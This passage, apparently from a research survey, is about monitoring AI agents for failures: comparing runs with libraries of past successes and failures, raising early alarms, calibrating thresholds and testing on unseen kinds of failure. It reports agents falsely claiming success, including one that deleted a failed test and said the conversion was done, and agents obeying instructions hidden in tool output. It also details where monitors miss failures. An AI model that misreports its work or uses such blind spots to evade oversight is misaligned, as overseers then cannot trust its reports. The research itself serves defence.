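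$$d^*(P) = \min_{V \in G} d_{\text{soft}}(P, V), \qquad \text{score}(P) = \frac{|d^*(P) - \mu|}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between stored successes, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The table gives the average AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones. The researchers took four tasks from BotFails, an existing benchmark, and recorded the other two themselves.

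| Detector | What it measures | BotFails | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPC | Distance from each point to the nearest stored path, and whether objects move together as usual | 0.891 | 0.876 |
| GnnT | Error in predicting where objects will go next | 0.812 | 0.896 |
| logpZO | How improbable an observation is under a learned model | 0.669 | 0.671 |
| AE-Recon | Error in rebuilding an observation | 0.656 | 0.663 |
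| AP-RMS | Average gap from the nearest stored path | 0.625 | 0.477 |
| FIDeL | Difference between parts of images | 0.593 | 0.605 |
| AP-Fréchet | Largest gap from the nearest stored path | 0.578 | 0.524 |
| lopO | Another measure of improbability | 0.530 | 0.467 |
| Soft-DTW | Elastic distance to the nearest stored path | 0.413 | 0.224 |

Soft-DTW came last on both sets and did worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.224 means it usually gave normal moments the higher score.

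Rolland and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but one possible cause is the absolute value in their formula, which can give a high score to a path that is unusually close to a stored success. If $\mu$ is 10 and $\sigma$ is 2, a path at distance 0 scores 5, while a failure at distance 12 scores only 1. TPC's formula also contains an absolute value and TPC did well, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

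Timing may be another cause. DTW matches every point of both sequences, so a good run starts far from every complete run and gets closer as the robot proceeds. Failures often come later, when the distance has already fallen. A threshold that changed during the run improved soft-DTW, but soft-DTW stayed far behind TPC. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using an elastic distance on unfinished runs without adapting it than against elastic distances in general.

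TPC is also a nearest-exemplar method because it compares each point with the closest stored path. It did best on BotFails without training a neural network, which supports comparing runs directly with successful ones when the representation suits the task. It was weaker on the conveyor belt, where objects never start in the same positions twice. Its AUROC there was 0.762, compared with 0.854 for GnnT, which predicts movement instead of looking up stored paths. A library of successful runs may be similarly weak for monitoring a language-model agent whose requests are always different.

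### When the agent changes

Agents also differ in how they fail. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 desktop computer tasks. One was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, and the other was a pipeline built on the much stronger Qwen3.7-plus.

The small agent typically failed by looping. Signs of repetition, such as returning to an earlier screen (AUROC 0.77) or repeating an action (0.75), were among the best predictors of its failures. The pipeline instead ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success, and it never declared failure. The best predictor of its failures was the number of words and symbols it had produced (0.80), and signs of repetition were not among the best.

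That count also worked for the small agent (0.82), so not every signal was specific to one agent. But the best combination of signals did not carry over. Adding a measure of unexpected screen changes significantly improved detection on the pipeline but made it slightly worse on the small agent.

A library of failures built from the small agent's loops would have few close matches for the pipeline's failures. A library of successes doesn't need examples of either kind of failure, but its distance measure still has to place failed runs farther from the stored successes, whatever went wrong in them.

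CURA learns normal behaviour from successful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, it caught 42% of the pipeline's failures. It caught 61% of those in tasks that used several applications, where the agent often struggled for a long time, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks. Most of the failures it missed were short, had little repetition and ended with a confident claim.

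One document task shows why a better threshold would not fix this. The agent followed its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong style. When given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

The library also needs updating when the agent changes. After Kumar and colleagues gave the pipeline a stronger planner, the old monitor's false-alarm rate tripled. Naagarajan and Streif made a much smaller change, adding randomness to how their agent chose its words. Their monitor's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and collecting new successful runs brought it back up to 0.814.

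### What each library can catch

A library of successes works better for unseen kinds of failure that look unusual, while a library of failures works better for known kinds that look almost normal. Using both would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. The table shows what to expect from each, based on these results and the earlier examples.

| Type of run | Library of failures | Library of successes |
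| --- | --- | --- |
| A failure much like a stored one | Usually catches it, even if most steps look normal | Catches it only if it looks unusual |
| An unseen kind with unusual steps, such as an invented order number | Misses it unless a stored failure happens to be close | Can catch it if the distance responds to the unusual detail |
| A retry loop | Catches it if the library holds a similar loop and the distance counts repeats | Catches it if the distance counts repeats |
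| An agent that politely gives up | Can catch it if the library holds similar cases, but may flag correct handovers too | Catches some cases, more reliably from activations than from text |
| A short, ordinary-looking run that ends in a false claim of success | Catches it only if it is closer to a stored failure than good runs are | Mostly misses it |
| A sound-looking plan based on a wrong belief | Misses it unless the distance captures the mistaken content | Misses it unless the distance captures the mistaken content |
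| Many runs that are harmful together but normal one by one | Misses them | Misses them |
| A good run that does something new | Usually passes it | Often raises a false alarm |

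## Can the alarm come in time, and without too many false alarms?

Monitors can warn of many familiar failures before a run ends, but often only shortly before. An operator can limit false alarms by setting the alarm threshold from good runs, as long as the agent and its tasks stay the same. This does not ensure that the monitor catches any new kind of failure. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

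### Good and bad runs begin alike

A monitor meant to prevent harm has to judge unfinished runs, so it must compare each one with the beginnings of its exemplars.

The three coding runs from earlier (the healthy run R E T, the retry loop R E T T T T T and the harmful run R E D T) all begin with R E. After two steps, both failures are therefore at distance 0 from the healthy run, and a monitor that raised an alarm then would flag every agent that reads a file and edits it. The harmful run can be detected at the third step, when the agent deletes a test. The retry loop still looks healthy at that step and becomes clear only after the agent runs the tests several more times.

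Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, measured how late the evidence of a failure tends to appear. Three LLM judges read failed agent runs and failed conversations from five benchmarks and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. They rated only 5% to 11% of turns highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. The judges knew how each run had ended, so their ratings do not show what a monitor could have noticed at the time. But the ratings are consistent with another of the study's results. A predictor trained on partial runs, each labelled with the full run's final outcome, was less accurate than one that also learned which turns mattered (70% against 81% on customer support, and 75% against 77% on a tool-using agent).

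Even a real mistake early in a run is weak evidence of failure, because agents often recover. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* that the two newest judges they tested flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful coding runs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* allows for this in its training data by treating the steps of a failed run as good until the first critical error that the agent does not correct. A failure library could likewise store each failure only from that error onwards, though someone would have to find the error.

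Some failures are visible as soon as they happen. The LLM judge in *StepShield* caught 85% of rogue runs in time, probably because the rogue step itself looked wrong.

### The dispute over early classification

Time-series researchers call this problem early classification: assigning a series to a class after seeing only its beginning. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, doubted that any published method could work in a real setting. Most studies had used only the ready-cut, aligned series of the UCR archive. In a continuous recording, they argued, three kinds of confusion would flood such methods with false alarms:

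- A harmless pattern can begin like the target. A system listening for "cat" would react to "cattle".
- Part of the target can be common on its own, as "light" is for a system listening for "lightweight".
- Unrelated events can produce the same trace, as "flour" and "flower" do in speech.

Withdrawing the alarm later does not help, because the purpose of an early alarm is to act on it immediately.

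Wu and colleagues tested six early-classification methods on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements in which actors either draw a gun or point a finger. When they shifted each test series up or down by a small random amount, roughly what tilting the camera by 1.9 degrees would do, the methods' accuracy fell from between 87% and 95% to between 59% and 71%. The methods relied on the archive's rescaling, which gives each series a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This rescaling requires the whole series, so the methods had been using data that would not yet be available when classifying early. In another test, Wu and colleagues placed GunPoint movements between long stretches of random data, and a leading method raised thousands of false alarms for every true one.

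Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, replied that a well-trained method simply waits when an opening is ambiguous. If many words in the training data begin with "cat", the method learns not to decide on that syllable. It weighs the cost of an error against the cost of delay, and tries to decide at the time $t$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = C_m(\hat{y} \mid y) + C_d(t)$$

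where $C_m$ is the cost of predicting class $\hat{y}$ when the true class is $y$, and $C_d$ is the cost of having waited until $t$.

Suppose one in ten runs that begin R E T turns into a loop, a false alarm does 5 units of harm, and each wasted test does 1. Raising an alarm immediately does 4.5 units of harm on average, because nine in ten alarms are false. Waiting two more steps does only 0.2, if those steps show whether the run is looping. But if one in ten runs with some other opening wipes a database, which does 100 units of harm, waiting does 10 on average. That is more than the 4.5 from an immediate alarm, so the alarm is worth raising even though nine in ten are false.

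Achenchabe and colleagues accepted that rescaling casts doubt on the accuracy reported for some methods, though many other methods do not depend on it. They also listed continuous streams as an open problem. The benchmark *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024), partly by the same researchers, added about thirty datasets without rescaling. It found that simple baselines, such as deciding once the classifier is confident enough, often did surprisingly well. *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022) extended the weighing of costs to streams of machine data, where a missed failure costs far more than an unnecessary technician visit.

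### Which arguments apply to agents?

An agent's run usually has a clear beginning and end, so it is more like the complete series that Achenchabe and colleagues consider than an endless recording. The rescaling problem also mostly disappears, because a model can embed each step without knowing the later ones. It would return if a monitor used a run's final length to measure the agent's progress.

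But all three kinds of confusion also occur in agent runs. Honest and harmful runs start the same way, honest debugging often involves repeated tests, and a deletion can look like an edit.

We also have to weigh the harm of a late alarm against that of a false one, since stopping an agent one step before it wipes a database is worth far more than stopping it one step after. But this requires estimating how likely a run's first steps are to lead to failure, which takes both good and bad runs that start the same way. A library of failures contains no good runs, and if the kind of failure is unseen, it has no bad runs of that kind either.

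Wu and colleagues exempt warnings based on a value nearing its limit, such as boiler pressure, or on a count of completed events. A monitor that counts failed queries gives this kind of warning, so it could stop the agent that sent the same query forty times even if the monitor couldn't recognise the start of a loop.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that early warnings can work on agents. The researchers trained a small neural network on successful and failed runs from four benchmarks to estimate, after each step, the chance that the run would fail within a chosen number of further steps. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures before the last step, depending on the benchmark. On average, warnings came with 15% to 39% of the run left, counting missed failures as 0%. Older methods for detecting anomalies in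 logs scored at most 12% on this measure.

Earlier warnings meant more misses on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When the network predicted whether a run would fail within the next three steps, it caught nearly every failure, with 17% of the run left on average. When it predicted whether the run would fail at any later point, it caught 88% of failures, with 55% of the run left on average. Every task in the test also appeared in training, so these results do not show how well the network would do on new tasks.

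### Adding up small surprises

One way to avoid reacting to a single odd step is to let suspicion build up. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* does this with a monitor trained only on healthy runs. A small network predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as the content of its output and the tool it uses, and the prediction error is the step's surprise. The monitor then keeps a running total, a method known as CUSUM:

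$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ is the surprise at step $t$ relative to healthy runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor keeps separate totals for content, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when any total passes the threshold.

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. If an agent's surprise is 1.2 at every step, each step adds 0.7 to the total, which reaches 3.5 at the fifth step and triggers the alarm. If the surprise is 2 at one step and −0.5 at the next two, the totals are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and there is no alarm.

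The study injected four kinds of failure into real agents' runs. The share of failures caught, given in the table, varied widely across nine collections of runs.

| Injected failure | What goes wrong | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looping | The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade | One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | The agent pursues a different goal | 66–86% in four of the five collections that included it |
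| Context corruption | The agent receives bad information | 0–20% for a wrong document, 5–50% for malformed data |

The monitor had no examples of any of these four kinds of failure. The perfect score on context corruption in the earlier comparison with an LLM judge came from a single, favourable collection. Adding checks on the content of tool results improved detection of corrupted content. Every monitor based on surprise at individual steps missed slow goal drift, even though CUSUM is designed to detect small, persistent changes.

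The paper plots one run for each kind of failure, and in those runs the alarm came one step after the failure began. But runs often end too soon after a failure begins for the monitor to catch it. On AFTraj-2K, the outside benchmark where the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, and it caught none of those. Only 53 of the 771 failures left the monitor at least nine steps, and it caught 51% of them.

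The study also tried to repair runs. Its main result used fixed checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, instead of the surprise alarm. These checks identified 55 of the 120 runs as wrong. The system returned each one to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue from there. This fixed 45% of those runs, while trying again without this help fixed 16%. The overall success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs broke no correct runs. The total can be checked only once the agent has an answer, so this alarm came late, but still in time because nobody had yet acted on the answer.

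Repairs after surprise alarms were less successful. In a separate test of 25 runs, retrying fixed four of the five cases of goal drift but no other kind of failure, since a broken tool returns the same bad result when called again. But the system did stop all five loops after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Setting a threshold from good runs

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate. For a nearest-exemplar monitor, it could work as follows:

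1. Collect $n$ good runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. For each run, record its smallest distance to the failure library at any point.
3. For a false-alarm limit of $\alpha$, multiply $\alpha$ by $n + 1$ and round down to get $j$.
4. Flag a new run if it ever comes closer to the library than the $j$-th smallest of these distances.

The earlier invented example had ten good runs, at distances of 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and upwards. For a 10% limit on false alarms, $j$ is 1, so the monitor flags anything closer than 0.35. A new good run is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking, and it causes an alarm only if it is the closest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. With a 5% limit, $j$ would be 0 and the monitor could never raise an alarm. A 5% limit requires at least 19 good runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

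Each good run must contribute only its most suspicious step, because a monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty.

The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. On τ²-Bench, Huang and colleagues aimed for 10% and got between 10.8% and 13.1%. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent good runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

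The calculation uses only good runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures. At a threshold of 0.35, the limit on false alarms holds, but the monitor in the example still misses all five runs that misdirected data. Gao found a similar problem with a monitor that read a model's activations to predict whether an agent would obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

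Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms requires examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each possible threshold on both successful and failed robot runs, and sets no threshold if none passes both tests. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a guarantee on recall, but only for future cases that are exchangeable with its labelled examples, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change the statistics. The guarantee does not cover an unseen kind of failure, because it breaks that assumption.

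The limit on false alarms depends on the same assumption about good runs, so it can stop holding when the agent or its tasks change. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it holds only approximately when a robot gets a new task. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor calibrated on one model and moved to another flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC fell to 0.53. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. Smaller changes can matter too, as when CURA's agent got a new planner. An operator would therefore need a new set of good runs after every significant change before relying on the limit again.

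### When failures are rare

Most benchmarks contain far more failures than an operator would see in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, looked for serious misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. An LLM judge checked whether the agent had made its work sound more complete or better verified than it was. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted.

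Severe cases made up 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own, or about 1% overall. Zhang's figure of around 2% comes from the public sessions alone. The true rates may be higher, because Zhang designed the judge to avoid false positives in severe cases.

If a share $\pi$ of runs are bad, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

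If 2% of 10,000 runs are bad, a monitor with 80% recall catches 160 of the 200 bad runs. If it also flags 10% of the 9,800 good runs, it raises 980 false alarms, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are true, is only 14%. If it flags 1% of the good runs, it raises 98 false alarms and its precision is 62%. The table shows the effect of rarer failures at the same recall.

| Share of runs that are bad | Precision if 10% of good runs are flagged | Precision if 1% are flagged |
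| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 14% | 62% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% |

A monitor can look much better on a benchmark than in everyday use if runs fail less often in everyday use. About a third of the τ²-Bench test runs fail, so when Huang and colleagues' monitor predicts failure at any later point, roughly 80% of its alarms are true. If only 2% of runs failed, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, 14% of its alarms would be true. Wu and colleagues' warning about false alarms may therefore apply to agents in everyday use even when benchmarks don't show the problem.

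### Ranking runs or stopping them

A monitor with 14% precision can still help people choose which runs to review. Reading the 1,140 flagged runs would uncover 160 failures, while reading 1,140 runs at random would uncover about 23. Reviewers could also start with the most suspicious runs and stop when they ran out of time, so they would not need an exact threshold. OpenAI has used a monitor to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and pass suspicious ones to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Ranking does not help reviewers find an unseen kind of failure that scores no higher than good runs, such as the misdirected data in the invented example.

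Stopping runs automatically requires much higher precision. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor would interrupt about six good runs for every bad one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where a failure costs $1,000 to clean up and responding to an alarm costs $200. If the response always prevents the failure, the monitor breaks even when one in five alarms is true. Over the 10,000 runs, a monitor with 14% precision would lose $68,000, and one with 62% precision would save $108,400.

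How much an alarm disrupts an agent's work also depends on what the system does next. Cancelling a long run wastes all the work so far, and the agent might have corrected its own mistake. Pausing to ask a person before the agent deletes data or sends an email disrupts much less, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms at those steps than elsewhere in the run.

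## What would a fair test look like?

A fair test leaves one whole kind of failure out of the monitor's examples, then measures how many of those failures the monitor catches. The test is simple to run, but the result depends heavily on how the tester divides failures into kinds, and several common mistakes make a monitor look better than it is.

### Removing one kind at a time

Suppose a tester has a collection of good and bad runs by one agent. The test has five steps:

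1. Write down the kinds of failure and assign every bad run to one of them, before computing any distances.
2. Choose one kind and remove all its runs from the library, and from any data that helps to train the embedding, choose the distance or adjust other settings.
3. Set the threshold on good runs that play no other part in the test, for example so that the monitor flags 5% of them.
4. Measure recall on the removed kind, and the false-alarm rate on fresh good runs.
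5. Put the kind back, remove another, and repeat until every kind has had its turn.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If a designer tried ten distance measures on all the failures and kept the best, the removed kind has already influenced the monitor. The designer can avoid this by choosing the measure that does best in a smaller left-out-kind test on the remaining kinds. LLM judges need the same care, because a prompt may still describe a kind of failure after the tester has removed its examples, as perhaps happened in the test by Felicia and colleagues.

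The tester should compare recall on the removed kind of failure with the false-alarm rate, and with recall on the same kind when the library contains other examples of it. Suppose the monitor catches 70% of these failures with examples in the library and 25% without, at a false-alarm rate of 5% in both cases. It generalises somewhat, since flagging at random would catch only 5%, but recall falls by 45 points without the examples. If it catches 25% either way, that kind of failure is hard to detect and the examples make no difference.

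New agents and new domains need the same treatment. The tester removes every run by one agent, good and bad, and tests on that agent alone. It is worth setting the threshold twice, once on the old agents' good runs, to see what would happen on the day of the switch, and once on the new agent's. Crossing the two removals separates their effects:

| | Agent in the library | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
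| Kind in the library | Ordinary performance | Effect of the agent alone |
| Kind removed | Effect of the kind alone | Both effects together |

The same table can be used for domains. For example, *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tests classifiers that follow a model's reasoning by holding out one category of mathematics problem at a time, which tests them on a new domain rather than a new kind of failure.

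### What counts as one kind?

How a tester defines kinds of failure can determine the result. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds tasks for agents, explains each failure and groups the failures by cause. The system collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

The researchers compared their groups with eight broad categories on 961 of these failures. One category, incomplete work, held 264 failures that fell into 163 finer groups. For example, some agents kept planning a call without making it, while others kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file.

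If a tester removes only the failures where the agent planned a call and never made it, the library still holds examples of agents that researched endlessly. Those runs may look similar, so the monitor has a fair chance of catching the removed failures. If the tester removes all examples of incomplete work, the monitor has to recognise an unfinished job from examples of agents breaking instructions or failing to check their work. A fair report gives both results, because the first test mostly covers new variants of known failures and the second covers new kinds of failure.

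No level of detail for grouping failures is obviously correct. The same 961 failures formed 23, 505 or 665 groups, depending on how strictly the system split them. People also disagree about where one group ends and another begins. When two annotators saw failures paired with the description of a similar but different group, each correctly rejected the match in 25 of 30 cases. So when a tester removes one kind of failure from the library, some examples of it may remain under a similar group's name, which would make the test too easy. A second labeller can find the doubtful cases so that the tester can leave them out of the library.

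The definition should also not depend on the distance measure the monitor uses. ProbeAgent's rule keeps a group only if its members are clearly more similar to each other, on average, than any of them is to a failure outside the group. The rule computes similarity from embeddings of the written explanations. If a monitor used the same embeddings, every removed group would be unusually far from the library, and the test would be too hard.

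Sorting failures into very fine kinds also causes practical problems. Among the 961 failures, the typical group had only one member, so a tester would have to pool recall over many groups. Only 27 of the 565 groups in the full collection included failures from more than one agent setup, which makes it hard to change the agent while keeping the kind of failure the same.

A kind of failure that appears in only one task is also hard to test, because removing it removes the task as well. ProbeAgent partly solves this with "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected cause of a failure but change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet and forgot to save the result, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save that result. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 48 led to no repeat of the error in any sibling task. Only 20 met the researchers' standard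 for a recurring behaviour, which required at least three siblings and a repeat in at least two thirds of them. For those 20, a tester can use siblings to change the domain while keeping the cause.

### Recall without detection

A monitor can have substantial recall on failures that it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled 100 requests correctly, and a program then made faulty copies of these runs by changing one step in each. The copies covered six types of fault, with 50 examples of each. Four of the types, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

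One LLM judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On those four types, its input was identical to that of the correct run, so its recall, between 34% and 76%, was just the rate at which it flagged correct runs. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, but none of the 50 faultless runs where the agent escalated a request because it was too late, not refundable or from the wrong customer. Faults that could occur only in refunds therefore appeared easy to detect.

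Comparing each fault with its clean parent, the correct run from which it was made, exposes the problem. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be 1 if the judge flags run $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $x_i^0$ be the clean parent of fault $x_i$. Paired discrimination is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) - \hat{y}(x_i^0)\right]$$

On the four hidden types, $\Delta$ was 0. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, its $\Delta$ on those types was 1, because it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its $\Delta$ was about −0.01.

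*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used a similar control on jailbreak detectors. One product, Lakera Guard, caught 95% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 82% of harmless requests in the same disguises. The 95% therefore does not show that it recognises harmful requests, though some customers may want a detector to flag the disguise itself.

A nearest-exemplar monitor could fail in the same way. If most of its exemplars come from refund requests, it may flag refunds in general, faulty or not. High recall on a kind of failure removed from the exemplars would then be weak evidence that the monitor can catch new failures, unless it also leaves the matching good runs unflagged.

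Real failures, unlike artificial ones, don't come with a fault-free version of the same run for comparison. The closest substitute is a successful run by the same agent on the same task, though the two will differ in other ways. Testing only on artificial faults is risky because a monitor may catch them more often than real ones. When Mohammadi had a model control the agent for 60 requests, an automatic checker found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 artificial early stops.

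### Other flattering scores

Near-copies of the same failure are the most obvious problem. If an agent attempts a task five times and fails the same way each time, a random split will probably put some attempts in the library and others in the test set. The remedy is to split by task, and by original incident where several runs imitate the same incident. This matters most when measuring recall on kinds of failure that remain in the library, because near-copies inflate that recall and so exaggerate the loss when a kind is removed.

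Synthetic failures often share a style. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of the other systems, but a different Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had an outside model paraphrase the synthetic ones, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Paraphrasing is therefore a useful check for reliance on style. For agent runs, the same model should write both the good and the bad runs, and any editing should apply to both, so that a monitor cannot tell them apart by style.

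Run length alone can account for much of a monitor's ability to tell good runs from bad ones, as it did in Naagarajan and Streif's test. The tester should report the AUROC of length alone and repeat the main comparison on good and bad runs of similar length. If the monitor works during a run, the tester should compare good and bad runs cut off at the same step.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the test results also inflates the score, as it probably did for Liao and Vemuri. Setting the threshold using good runs from outside the test set avoids this problem. Publishing the planned comparisons in advance helps prevent the same problem with all the other choices. Mohammadi posted the predictions and the five comparisons for a follow-up experiment before its runs began.

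### BELLS and tests for future failures

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien et al., 2024) proposed a benchmark with three planned sets of tests for safeguards that check a language model's inputs and outputs. One set would cover established failures, and another would cover more complex systems such as agents. The third would cover emerging failures, to estimate how well a safeguard catches problems its developers did not know about. Outside organisations could keep some of those tests private so that developers could not prepare for them.

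Dorn and Variengien (2024) sketched the measurement in workshop slides also titled *BELLS*. A developer trains a safeguard at one date, and testers then try it on failures that appear later. The drop in accuracy is the generalisation gap. The advantage over removing kinds of failure by hand is that these failures were unknown when the developer built the safeguard. However, new failures tend to arrive with new models and new uses, so the gap mixes the effect of the kind of failure with the effects of the agent and the domain.

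In 2024 the team built only one test, from the set on complex systems. It contained 200 runs of agents playing text adventure games, half of them under instructions to behave as unethically as possible. After 80 steps, a simple detector could tell the two halves apart well, but the test did not involve an unseen kind of failure.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, then limited the project to single prompts and acknowledged that the first version had lacked a fully robust evaluation protocol. They found that some specialised detectors recognised familiar jailbreak styles but caught almost no harmful requests written in an unfamiliar encoding, which is at least a warning about unseen variants. BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, compares 33 systems on 11 categories of harm and 13 known jailbreak techniques. Neither successor covers agents or includes the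 tests for emerging failures.

### How often is the next failure of an unseen kind?

A monitor's poor recall on kinds of failure it has never seen matters little if those kinds almost never occur. The Good–Turing method estimates their share of future failures by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures observed.

Suppose that kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all failures, and that an operator has collected $n$ independent failures. Kind $k$ is missing from the collection with probability $(1-p_k)^n$, so the expected chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is

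$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

The operator does not know the shares, but can count $f_1$, the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_k n\,p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

Dividing by $n$ gives almost the same sum as before, with $n-1$ in place of $n$. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat{u} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can also explain $f_1/n$ more intuitively by removing each failure from the collection in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the rest. A kind is missing only if it occurred once, so $f_1/n$ is the share of failures that would have been new.

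Alan Turing devised the estimate while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but that Good later forgot the details.

If 200 failures include 18 kinds that occurred once, the estimate is 18/200, or 9%. One approximate 95% interval that Chang and colleagues tested is

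$$\hat{u} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n}$$

where $f_2$ is the number of kinds that occurred twice. If $f_2$ is 10, the interval runs from about 3% to 15%. A guarantee that holds for any set of shares is much looser. With the bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), 200 failures give a margin of 36 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes about 10,000 failures.

The operator can now combine the estimate with the monitor's recall on seen and unseen kinds:

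$$\text{recall} = (1-\hat{u})\,R_{\text{seen}} + \hat{u}\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose a monitor's recall is 80% on kinds of failure it has seen and 10% on kinds it hasn't. Of 1,000 future failures, about 910 would be of seen kinds, and the monitor would catch 728 of them. It would catch 9 of the other 90, so its overall recall would be about 74%. Unseen kinds would make up 9% of the failures but 31% of the misses.

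The two recall figures must use the same definition of a kind as $\hat{u}$. In ProbeAgent's full collection, 361 of the 1,244 failures were the only one in their group, so the estimate is 29%. A stricter grouping of the same failures gives about 40%. With the eight broad categories, the estimate would be below 1%, since at most eight kinds can have occurred once. These figures only illustrate the effect of the definition, because the system chose new tasks in response to earlier failures instead of sampling at random. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the estimate to short pieces of text and found that it stayed near 100% when the grouping was so fine that nearly every piece was its own kind.

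A left-out-kind test may also overestimate $R_{\text{unseen}}$. It works best with common kinds of failure, which supply enough examples, but the kinds still missing from a large collection are mostly rare and may be stranger. One check is to leave out each of the 18 one-off failures in turn and count how many the monitor catches. This test matches the estimate exactly, but 18 failures can only measure recall to within about 23 percentage points either way.

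The estimate assumes that the agent and its tasks stay the same. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) can correct for a known change in the mix of tasks. If refunds are 20% of the test but will be 40% of real work, each new failure in a refund counts double. This weighting can't correct for a switch to a new model whose failures nobody has sampled. The estimate also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, and it includes only failures that somebody has recognised.

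A developer who checks the estimate after every run and stops testing as soon as it looks low will often stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tested it on about 5,000 real coding sessions with 538 categories of failure. The true chance that the next session would show an unseen failure fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. Confirming that it was below 10% took an average of 3,045 reliably labelled sessions. Using a cheap LLM labeller with random checks cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

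### An experiment on nearest-exemplar monitors

The experiment would start with ordinary failures by one agent on many tasks, plus a smaller set of artificial faults with clean parents. People who have not seen the monitor's distances would sort the failures by cause, at a broad level and a fine one. The left-out-kind test would then compare the monitor with these baselines at the same false-alarm rate:

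| Baseline | What it would mean if the monitor did no better |
| --- | --- |
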